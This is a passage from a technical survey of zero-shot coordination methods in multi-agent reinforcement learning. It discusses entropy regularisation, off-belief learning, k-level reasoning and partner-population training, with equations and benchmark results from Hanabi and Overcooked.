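The learned relabellings beat the true symmetries by 13 points, so a large part of the miscoordination involved more than colour names. Results were less convincing in OvercookedV2, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. On the one kitchen layout tested, cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because agents became much worse with their own partners. The method also fails in the two-lever game, because even this larger set of relabellings contains none that turns "repeat" into "switch".

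### More randomness during training

A simpler way to get symmetric policies is to change one number in an ordinary training method. Policy-gradient methods usually include a small bonus for entropy,

$$-\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau) \log \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely and keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove that if the coefficient $\alpha$ is above some threshold, training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. This policy has to be equivariant. Relabelling it would produce another end point of training, but there is only one, so the relabelled policy must be the policy itself.

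In one example game, two players each choose A, B or C. The team earns 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Agents trained by ordinary self-play learn to choose A or B, and a large population of them averages 0 in cross-play. When $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, the agents in every run learn to prefer C, which earns 1 with any partner.

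Agents trained this way act rather randomly, which lowers their score, so after training the designer makes each agent always take its most probable action. This keeps the policy symmetric and often recovers most of the lost score.

The next table shows the results for IPPO agents in Hanabi. The higher coefficient is 0.05 with two to four players and 0.08 with five.

| Players | Cross-play, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Cross-play, higher $\alpha$ | Self-play, higher $\alpha$ |
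|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

With a different network design, the five-player cross-play score reached 23.59. In two-player games, the high-entropy agents did better with strangers than agents from any earlier specialised method, without any information about the symmetries. They also coordinated almost perfectly with agents trained with a different entropy coefficient, as long as both coefficients were high and close together. These results suggest that standard methods had weak cross-play in earlier comparisons partly because nobody had varied the entropy coefficient widely enough.

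But the entropy threshold can be so high that agents no longer learn to play well. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of Cat and Dog in which Alice earns 1 by ending the game. When removing the wall subtracts 3 from the reward, high-entropy agents learn to remove it and earn 7. When it subtracts 8, removing the wall could still earn 2, which is more than Alice gets for ending the game. But the entropy needed to stop Bob from guessing a meaning for the light also makes him so unreliable at naming a visible animal that Alice learns to end the game instead. With lower entropy, the agents go back to learning incompatible codes for the light.

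The same problem appeared in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents could barely play. The theorem assumes a separate set of probabilities for every history, and it assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues first announced a version that also covered the noisy, finite steps of real training, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now leave it as a conjecture.

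### When nothing tells the options apart

In some games no option stands out, so a symmetric policy can do no better than chance. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. Other-Play scrambles the cards' colours and positions, which leaves a one-in-five chance of matching. People might look at the card they have in mind and follow each other's gaze. The paper's method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), gives agents a similar way to coordinate.

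Each agent's network computes an attention map, which shows how strongly the network draws on each part of the image the agent sees. MATE adds two things to Other-Play.

- At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as an extra input, translated into its own labels.
- During training, an object detector marks the relevant objects, and each agent earns a bonus for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next.

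The agents have seven steps to align their attention before they pick a card. In 48 training runs, MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with strangers. Every other method tested, including high-entropy training, stayed at chance with strangers. MATE also fell to chance when the experimenters removed Other-Play or either of MATE's two additions to it.

The comparison in the card game measures the value of a communication channel more than the quality of the learning rules. Without the attention maps, the agents cannot observe each other before they choose, so no learning rule that ignores colours and positions could do better than chance. MATE's designers must also agree on more than Other-Play's do, because every agent has to produce attention maps in a shared format and show them to its partner.

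MATE's advantage was smaller in two richer games, where agents can also learn from what their partners do. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 with strangers and plain IPPO scored 0.229. In OvercookedV2, MATE averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for high-entropy training, but the last two figures have standard errors of 11 and 14. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about two thirds of the game, which limited how much the attention maps could help. Benintendi and colleagues have not yet tested MATE with human partners.

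### Separate seeds and separate programs

Nearly all of these cross-play scores come from agents that one team trained with one program, changing only the random seed or the network design. Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work for designers who share an idea but each write their own code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play.

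Wolski and colleagues created 22 versions of an IPPO program with Other-Play. The versions differed in details such as the type and depth of the network, its initial weights, the learning-rate schedule, the discount factor and the limits on the size of each update. They trained each version on Yokai with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. Half the versions averaged less than 5 points in self-play, and the researchers excluded these so that they would not mistake incompetent play for miscoordination.

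| Partners among the 11 remaining versions | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 is well within the statistical error, so for Other-Play in this game, separate seeds were a fair substitute for separate versions. Leaving out the weak versions is reasonable, since a designer can check self-play before meeting any partner. But the result covers only one game, one learning rule and one underlying training method. A single team also chose the list of variations and applied them to its own code. Independent teams working from a written description might interpret the rule differently, for example by disagreeing about which symmetries a game has, and nobody has tested Other-Play that way.

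## Agreeing on how to interpret a partner's actions

Other-Play trains agents not to rely on colour names and other arbitrary labels, but the agents can still learn conventions such as "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card". Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead fixes how agents interpret actions. The designers agree on a policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks legal actions at random. During training, every agent interprets past moves as if $\pi_0$ had chosen them.

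Instead of playing $\pi_0$, the agents learn a new policy $\pi_1$ that acts as well as possible assuming that all past moves came from $\pi_0$ and all future moves will come from $\pi_1$. The two assumptions are inconsistent, because every future move eventually becomes a past one, but this is deliberate. Under these assumptions, an agent can count on its partner to act sensibly later, but not to find a hidden meaning in what the agent does now.

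### The update

Let $B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ be agent $i$'s private belief if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. The counterfactual value of its history is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_\tau B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected return if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from the full record $\tau$ onwards. The value of taking action $a$ first is

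$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a) = \sum_\tau B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right],$$

where $s$ is the current state and $\tau'$ is the record one step later. OBL turns these values into a policy with a softmax:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{e^{Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a')/\lambda}}.$$

At a low temperature $\lambda$ ($T$ in the original), the agent nearly always takes the best action. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so chance events in training do not determine which of them the agent favors.

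### Cat and Dog with a random past

If Alice acts at random, she switches the light on as often for cats as for dogs. If Bob interprets a lit bulb as a random action, he learns nothing about the animal from it, so he passes (98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.1). If the wall is down, he can see the animal and names it for a reward of 10.

Alice plans her move assuming Bob will act this way. Using the light is worth about 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth $10 - 5 = 5$, so she removes the wall. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents this way, and the agents earned 5 both with their training partners and with each other. Hayler and colleagues also treat this as the best strategy for strangers in this game.

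Older models of limited reasoning also start from a random player, but they make the same assumption about a partner's future actions as about its past ones. In k-level reasoning, a level-1 player plays the best response to a random partner, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the more general cognitive hierarchy, each level responds to a mixture of the levels below. A level-1 Alice therefore expects Bob to choose at random even if she shows him the animal, so she ends the game for a payoff of 1.

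At higher levels, the cognitive-hierarchy agents in the same experiment learned incompatible light codes instead of the grounded solution. One likely reason is that an Alice who ends every game gives the next Bob no practice responding to the light. His responses are then arbitrary results of his training, and the Alice who trains with him can adapt to them as if they were a code.

The difference matters even in games where players take turns and see everything. In such a game, OBL finds the optimal policy at its first level, while a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves, because each level corrects the assumption of random play only one move further ahead.

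### What the theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ and the temperature determine $\pi_1$ uniquely. At the last decision of the game, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on the belief under $\pi_0$, and the softmax turns these values into a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities fix the values at the previous decision, and so on back to the first move. Self-play can't be solved backward in this way, because Bob's best reply to the light depends on Alice's current policy, which depends on his, whereas in OBL his interpretation depends only on $\pi_0$. Designers who do the OBL calculation separately therefore get the same policy, and their agents score as well together as a team trained jointly.

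The second theorem is that $\pi_1$ scores at least as well as $\pi_0$, apart from a small loss. The proof replaces $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ one step at a time, starting from the end of the game. At each replacement, all earlier moves still come from $\pi_0$ and all later ones from $\pi_1$, so the assumptions behind the action values hold. Always choosing the action with the highest value therefore could not lower the score, and the small loss arises because the softmax sometimes chooses other actions.

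Hu and colleagues put the shortfall at no more than $\lambda/e$ per decision, but this is too low when there are three or more actions. If one action is worth $1.5\lambda$ more than two others, for example, the softmax loses about $0.46\lambda$, while $\lambda/e$ is only $0.37\lambda$. A bound of $\lambda \ln|A|$ does hold, because the softmax maximises expected value plus $\lambda$ times entropy, and entropy is at most $\ln|A|$. This gives

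$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - t_{\max}\,\lambda \ln|A|,$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the game. The loss still vanishes as the temperature approaches zero, so the theorem's main conclusion stands.

The third result concerns a $\pi_0$ that ignores private information. Among the records that fit an agent's history,

$$B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) \propto P_{\text{chance}}(\tau) \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid \tau^{j}_t),$$

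where $P_{\text{chance}}$ covers the deal and other random events, and $j$ is the agent that acts at step $t$. If $\pi_0$ chooses each action with the same probability whatever the acting agent privately knows, the product is the same for every record and cancels out. Only the rules and the observations affect the belief. As the temperature approaches zero, $\pi_1$ becomes an optimal grounded policy, meaning the best way to play when nobody infers anything from a partner's choices. Agents with such a policy still communicate. Alice removes the wall because she knows that Bob will use what he sees.

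A random player of Hanabi does not quite meet this condition, because a hint must match at least one card. A hand with five colours and five ranks allows ten different hints, but a hand with two of each allows only four. A random player is therefore more likely to give any particular valid hint for the second hand, so the choice of hint reveals a little about the hand. *The Convention Gap* measures such effects by taking the probability that a played card fails, judged by the hints' literal content and the visible cards, and subtracting the actual failure rate. In simulations with random hinters, this gap was only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points.

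Uniqueness also requires that only one agent acts at a time. Designers can put simultaneous moves into an order and hide the first move from the second player, who then assumes that it came from $\pi_0$. The result is unique but can be poor. In the earlier game with ten levers, the second player assumes that the first pulled a random lever, so it expects a reward of 0.1 from each of the nine identical levers and only 0.09 from the tenth. Both players therefore choose at random among the nine, and their expected reward is 0.11, compared with 0.9 under Other-Play.

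### Imagined transitions in large games

In a large game, a program cannot list every history and work backwards. It could play with $\pi_0$ up to some step, switch to $\pi_1$ and learn only from that step, but $\pi_0$'s random play rarely reaches the positions that good players reach. Hu and colleagues instead combine real games between $\pi_1$ agents with imagined moves.

1. They first train a belief network, like the one in Learned Belief Search, on games played with $\pi_0$.
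2. In a real game, the acting agent chooses an action with its current policy.
3. The program draws a hand from the belief network and makes a copy of the game in which the agent holds it.
4. It carries out the action in the copy, lets the partner reply there with $\pi_1$, and continues to the agent's next turn.
5. It trains the action's value towards the rewards in the copy plus the estimated value of the agent's best next action:

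$$y = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(\tau'^i_{t+2}, a).$$

The real game then continues with the real cards.

The copy removes any benefit from a private code. Suppose Alice starts to hint "red" only when Bob's newest card is playable. In the real game, Bob would gain by playing that card after the hint. But the program evaluates his action using a hand drawn as if a random player had given the hint, and in that hand the newest card is often unplayable. Giving the agents grounded beliefs as an extra input would not stop them from learning conventions from the real outcomes.

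### From one level to the next

Designers can repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player, a level-3 agent as those of a level-2 player, and so on. Level-1 Hanabi players tend to hint cards that are useful to know about, so a level-2 player can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, it can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. At every level, the agent still expects its partners to play well in future. If the policy eventually stops changing, agents interpret past moves correctly, and the policy is an equilibrium apart from the softmax loss.

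More levels do not help in Cat and Dog. Level-1 Alice is equally unlikely to use the light for a cat and for a dog, so the light still carries no information and every level should earn 5. In practice, she uses the light so rarely that a program has few examples to learn from that it carries no information. Hu and colleagues found that separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, and suggested raising the temperature to fix this.

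### Results in Hanabi

The next table gives results for two-player Hanabi, averaged over five training runs. Rank Bot was trained with Other-Play and mostly hints ranks to mark playable cards. Color Bot is similar but received extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate people's moves on a board game website.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
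|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how well a team can play with almost no conventions. It knows both the colour and the rank of over 60% of the cards it plays. It knows only the rank of another 28%, but the ones that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. Its self-play and cross-play scores are nearly equal, as the uniqueness theorem predicts. But these comparisons vary only the random seed. Wolski and colleagues tested different versions of a program for Other-Play and left open whether OBL would hold up as well.

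Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is expected because Rank Bot came from one of the same five Other-Play runs. With Clone Bot, even level 1 beats Other-Play by five points. But deeper reasoning does not always work better with a new partner. In three-player games, level 2 had the best score with Clone Bot, 14.09, although level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

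In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) ran a later test with stronger stand-ins for people. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. Over 1,000 games with these partners, OBL level 4 averaged 21.04 and Other-Play 13.91. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 in self-play. OBL used no human data, yet it beat every method that learned from the challenge's small public collection of human games. Nobody has yet confirmed these results with real people.

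The main convention that OBL develops at higher levels is, in effect, that a colour hint marks a playable card. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that level-5 agents make 40% of their plays immediately after a partner hints the card's colour. Judged by literal content, 41% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. This convention fits the agents' rising scores with Color Bot and their falling scores with Rank Bot after level 2. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped both players from playing such cards immediately, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the players played many of the same cards a turn later. The agents had not trained under this restriction, so retraining would probably recover some of the loss.

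### K-level reasoning with moving partners

K-level reasoning does better in Hanabi than one would expect from Cat and Dog, if all the levels train at once. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained five levels both sequentially and synchronously. In sequential training, each level trained for 24 hours with a fully trained agent from the level below. In synchronous training, all five levels trained during the same 24 hours and regularly received updated copies of their partners.

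| Level-5 agent | With its own level-4 partner | With level-4 partners from other runs | Cross-play between level-5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 22.77 | 17.04 | 17.17 |
| Synchronous training | 23.47 | 23.16 | 22.14 |

The sequentially trained agents lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their own level-4 partner but in about 20% with level-4 partners from other runs. After synchronous training, agents lost all their lives in 0.6% of games with level-4 partners from other runs. An agent can learn to exploit the quirks of a partner that has finished training, but the quirks of a partner that is still learning soon change. The learning partner's behaviour over the whole of training is also more random, so its actions reveal less about its hidden information. Cui and colleagues confirmed this by training belief networks on a level-1 agent's games. The networks' predictions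 were less accurate when the games came from ten stages of the agent's training (a cross-entropy of 1.70) than when they came only from its final version (1.58).

The best k-level method trains one more agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with Clone Bot. OBL level 4 scores slightly higher in cross-play and about the same with Clone Bot (16.76 in one study and 16.00 in the other). K-level reasoning needs neither a belief network nor a simulator that can continue a game with different cards. But it is not guaranteed to find a grounded policy, and its level-1 agents average only about 4 points in self-play because they learned to play with a partner that acts at random.

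### Off-team learning

OBL's uniqueness theorem assumes exact beliefs, but the belief network can be wrong in situations it has not seen. For level 1, it trains on games between random players, who score close to zero, and then has to predict hands in games that reach about 20 points. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trains the network on positions from the stronger games as well. The program draws a hand from the current belief network, simulates one more move by the lower-level policy and uses the result as a training example. It does not use the real hands from those games because the players' conventions would then influence the network's predictions.

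In a version of Hanabi with two lives, where the program did not filter out impossible hands, the ordinary network produced a possible hand on only about 83% of steps, and the new one on more than 99.5%. The level-1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

A second change has the OBL agent practise with partners from neighbouring levels. It can do this without adopting their conventions because it still interprets their past moves through the belief network. In standard Hanabi, ordinary OBL peaked at 24.10 in cross-play at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both changes, it reached 24.30 at level 5. Later work has weakened the case for using a belief network and levels, since the high-entropy independent learners described earlier scored 24.45 without either.

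### What grounded play gives up

Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary VDN team on the same system, and it averaged 24.27 in self-play. Level 1 scores more than three points lower, which is roughly what a team loses by playing Hanabi without conventions. In Cat and Dog, the loss is half of the possible return. Higher levels recover most of the loss in Hanabi, but only through conventions that develop step by step from grounded play.

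People use some conventions that OBL does not develop this way. Fukushima and Puphal compared OBL agents with players from an online community that teaches its own system of conventions. The agents' convention gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2 for the human players. On most common kinds of play, the human gap was close to that of the higher-level agents. The largest difference came when a colour hint pointed to one card and the partner immediately played another, as in the finesse. People played 193 cards that no hint had touched in this way. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

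Level-5 agents rarely make such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express these hints. If lower-level players never use a hint about one card to mean another, players at the next level have no reason to read it that way, so adding levels may not be enough. IMPROVISED, the search method described earlier, does produce finesses.

OBL also ignores conventions that partners form during a game, because it attributes even a partner's most recent moves to $\pi_0$. In the earlier game with two levers and two pulls, an OBL player assumes that its partner's second pull is random even after a match, so both levers look equally good. The players choose at random again and average 0 instead of 0.5. More levels do not help, because the second pull remains random at every level. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each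 other within a game and that OBL does not capture this.

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this drawback. Benintendi and colleagues use the shared attention maps described earlier, which let agents settle on an object during the game. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that score well with one another and uses cross-play scores to find such sets in a population of trained agents. A policy that adapts to its partner can belong to several sets, so an agent could use an efficient convention with partners who know it and a different one with others.

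## Training with many different partners

Other-Play and off-belief learning both assume that the partner's designer has adopted the same learning rule. A designer who cannot count on any agreement can instead prepare an agent for varied partners, usually by building a population whose members play differently and training the agent to do well with all of them.

### The two-stage objective

Call the population $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K\}$. In the second stage, the designer trains a best response to it, meaning the policy that scores highest on average with its members:

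$$\mathrm{BR}(\Pi) = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

The partners' policies stay fixed during this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The full problem, in a form close to that of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, is to find the population whose best response does well with the partners it will eventually meet:

$$\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \Pi_{\text{test}}}\left[J(\mathrm{BR}(\Pi), \pi')\right].$$

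Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the second stage. But designers cannot sample the future partners in $\Pi_{\text{test}}$, so most research has focused on building the population.

Nobody tells the agent which partner it has. To adapt, it must see its partner's actions or their effects, remember them, and have enough of the game left to use what it has learned. Usually a recurrent network learns to do this without explicitly estimating the partner's type. For example, two agents that meet in a corridor can both pass on the left or both on the right. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can watch which way its partner moves and do the same.

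Cat and Dog gives no such opportunity. Suppose the population contains equal numbers of self-play teams with each light code, and their Bobs respond at random if they see the animal. An Alice who trains with these Bobs would average 0 by using the light and −4.83 by removing the wall, so she ends the game for 1. She would remove the wall only if more than 59% of the Bobs named a visible animal correctly. A Bob who trains with the population's Alices passes and scores 0.5. He could learn an Alice's code from the score only if he played repeated games with her.

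### Overcooked

Most experiments with this approach use a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, which has five standard layouts. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so unlike Hanabi players, they have no private information about the state.

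- In Cramped Room, the cooks share a small space and easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

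Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents were usually adapted to traffic in one direction only, and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. Agents that had trained with a network imitating human play scored significantly higher than self-play agents. They also scored higher than agents from a population whose members had all trained together. Joint training pushes the members towards the same way of playing, which reduces the variety that a population is meant to provide.

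### Random seeds and past checkpoints

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), avoids this by training the partners separately. It runs self-play 32 times with different random seeds, which can lead to different conventions. From each run it keeps three checkpoints, or saved copies of the policy: one from the start of training, one from when the agent reached half its final reward, and one from the end. The best response then trains with all 96 partners. The earlier checkpoints represent less skilled players and require no extra training.

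The checkpoints mattered more than any other source of variety. The next table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode with partners the agents had not trained with.

| Test partner | FCP | Final copies only | Final copies only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

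Varying the size and design of the partners' networks helped only when the checkpoints were missing.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from every training method, in random order. Teams with FCP agents had the highest average score (p < 0.001 for every comparison), and participants preferred FCP agents to all the others. The FCP agents also used the two cooking pots about equally often, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. FCP did better than an agent that had trained with a network imitating people, but that network had learned from only half of the five human games recorded for each layout.

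A population of this kind contains only agents that were learning to maximise the game's reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, although this takes many extra moves. An FCP agent that has seen only onion soup spoils the player's plan. The paper proposes including partners with such preferences in the population, even if these lower the score.

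### Trajectory diversity

Different seeds may still produce similar partners, so several methods add a term for diversity to the partners' training objective. A general form is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\; \sum_{k} J(\pi_k, \pi_k) + \alpha\, D(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K),$$

where $J(\pi_k, \pi_k)$ is a partner's self-play score, $D$ measures how much the partners differ, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. TrajeDi (trajectory diversity), from 2021, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the games that the policies produce, according to Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. In its standard form this is

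$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_k}\left[\log \frac{P(\tau \mid \pi_k)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j P(\tau \mid \pi_j)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if all the policies produce the same games with the same probabilities, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, if each game could have come from only one policy. In Cat and Dog, the divergence is $\log 2$ for two teams with opposite light codes and zero for two teams that differ only in what Bob would do without the wall.

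This measure ignores the reward, so two cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes count as different, even though they could exchange partners without any loss. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's moves. Many compatible strategies lead to one outcome, and a single strategy that is incompatible with them leads to another. A related method, which rewards differences in the agents' action probabilities, typically found several of the compatible strategies and missed the incompatible one.

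### Low cross-play and sabotage

Cross-play scores are a more direct test of whether two conventions conflict. LIPO (2023) trains partners to be incompatible with each other. In the version that Sarkar and colleagues use as a baseline, the designer trains partners one after another, and the $n$-th maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \hat{\pi}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the earlier partner with which $\pi_n$ scores highest. Suppose the first team in Cat and Dog has learned "lit means cat" and $\alpha = 1$. A second team with the same code gets $10 - 10 = 0$, while one with the opposite code gets $10 + 10 = 20$.

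In longer games, a policy can also lower its cross-play score by losing on purpose. Suppose two compatible teams of cooks each earn 200 points, and mixed teams also earn 200. With $\alpha = 1$, the second team's objective is $200 - 200 = 0$. Its members could begin each game with a "handshake", in which one cook puts a plate in an odd place and the other picks it up. If nobody picks up the plate, the first cook stops working. If the team makes one fewer soup because of the handshake, self-play falls to 180 and cross-play to about 0, so the objective rises to about 180. The second team still cooks in the same way as before, so the population has gained a partner that stops working when the handshake fails, but no new cooking convention.

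CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, counters this with "mixed-play". Each mixed-play game has two parts.

1. Up to a random time step, the program picks actions from either self-play or cross-play. Training ignores these moves.
2. For the rest of the game, $\pi_n$ plays with itself, and training rewards a high score.

After a failed handshake, the agent can no longer tell whether it should now try to lose or to win. If mixed-play has enough weight, sabotage costs more than it gains. The full objective is

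$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \hat{\pi}) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \hat{\pi}),$$

where $J_M$ is the expected score in the second part of mixed-play.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the mixed-play weight $\beta$ in a game where two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space and lose heavily if either steps off the end. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games. With $\beta = 0.5$, no player stepped off, and the team earned the maximum of 2 in self-play. With $\beta = 1$, the team copied the first team's moves exactly in 24% of cross-play games, so too much mixed-play makes the partners less diverse.

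For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions in this way. Their final agent learned to play well with copies of itself while also imitating all eight, rather than being trained purely as a best response to them. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, it averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play, 2.08 for ordinary self-play, and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The study did not include FCP. Fewer than half of the situations in these games clearly matched one of the eight conventions. The most common match was the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, for 20 of the 25 people, and one of two other conventions for the remaining five.

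### Unfamiliar states or conflicting conventions

Poor cross-play in Overcooked may come from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, but suggested that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) first separates the two causes in a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can work out the animal whichever button she presses, so the players need no convention. Self-play agents still failed with strangers because each Bob had seen only the buttons his own Alice favoured. A Bob trained with a random Alice got a perfect score with every partner.

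They then trained ten agents in Overcooked by self-play, but started the games from a wide range of positions. The positions came from every tenth step of games between all pairs of the ten agents, and the program collected new ones ten times during training. The agents never trained with each other.

| Layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
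|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts hardly test coordination, since ordinary self-play agents do as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. In the other three, varied starting positions more than doubled the two lowest cross-play scores. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. However, a gap of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring, and the starting positions came from games with the same agents that appeared in the test, so they contained some information about those partners.

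OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, limits how far the cooks can see and adds several recipes. Often only one cook can see which recipe to make, and in the experiments a wrong dish could lose the team points. The new layouts pose three kinds of problem. In "grounded coordination" layouts, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe, as Alice can to remove the wall. "Test-time protocol" layouts have no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and could use this to work out a code during the game. In "demo cook" layouts, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting an ingredient in the pot.

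The next table gives results for the simpler layout of each kind. The first column of scores is for ordinary self-play agents with their own partners, and the rest are cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play | Ordinary agents | Varied starts | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

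Varied starts are no longer enough, except perhaps in the demo layout. FCP does best in the first two layouts but still does far worse than self-play. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population for FCP and suggest that a larger one might do better.

### One partner in many kitchens

Unfamiliar situations can also come from a new task. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) propose in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varies the task and keeps a single partner, a copy of the agent itself. It maximises

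$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi, \pi)\right],$$

where $m$ is a task from a large set $\mathcal{M}$ and $J_m$ is the expected return in that task. No population is necessary.

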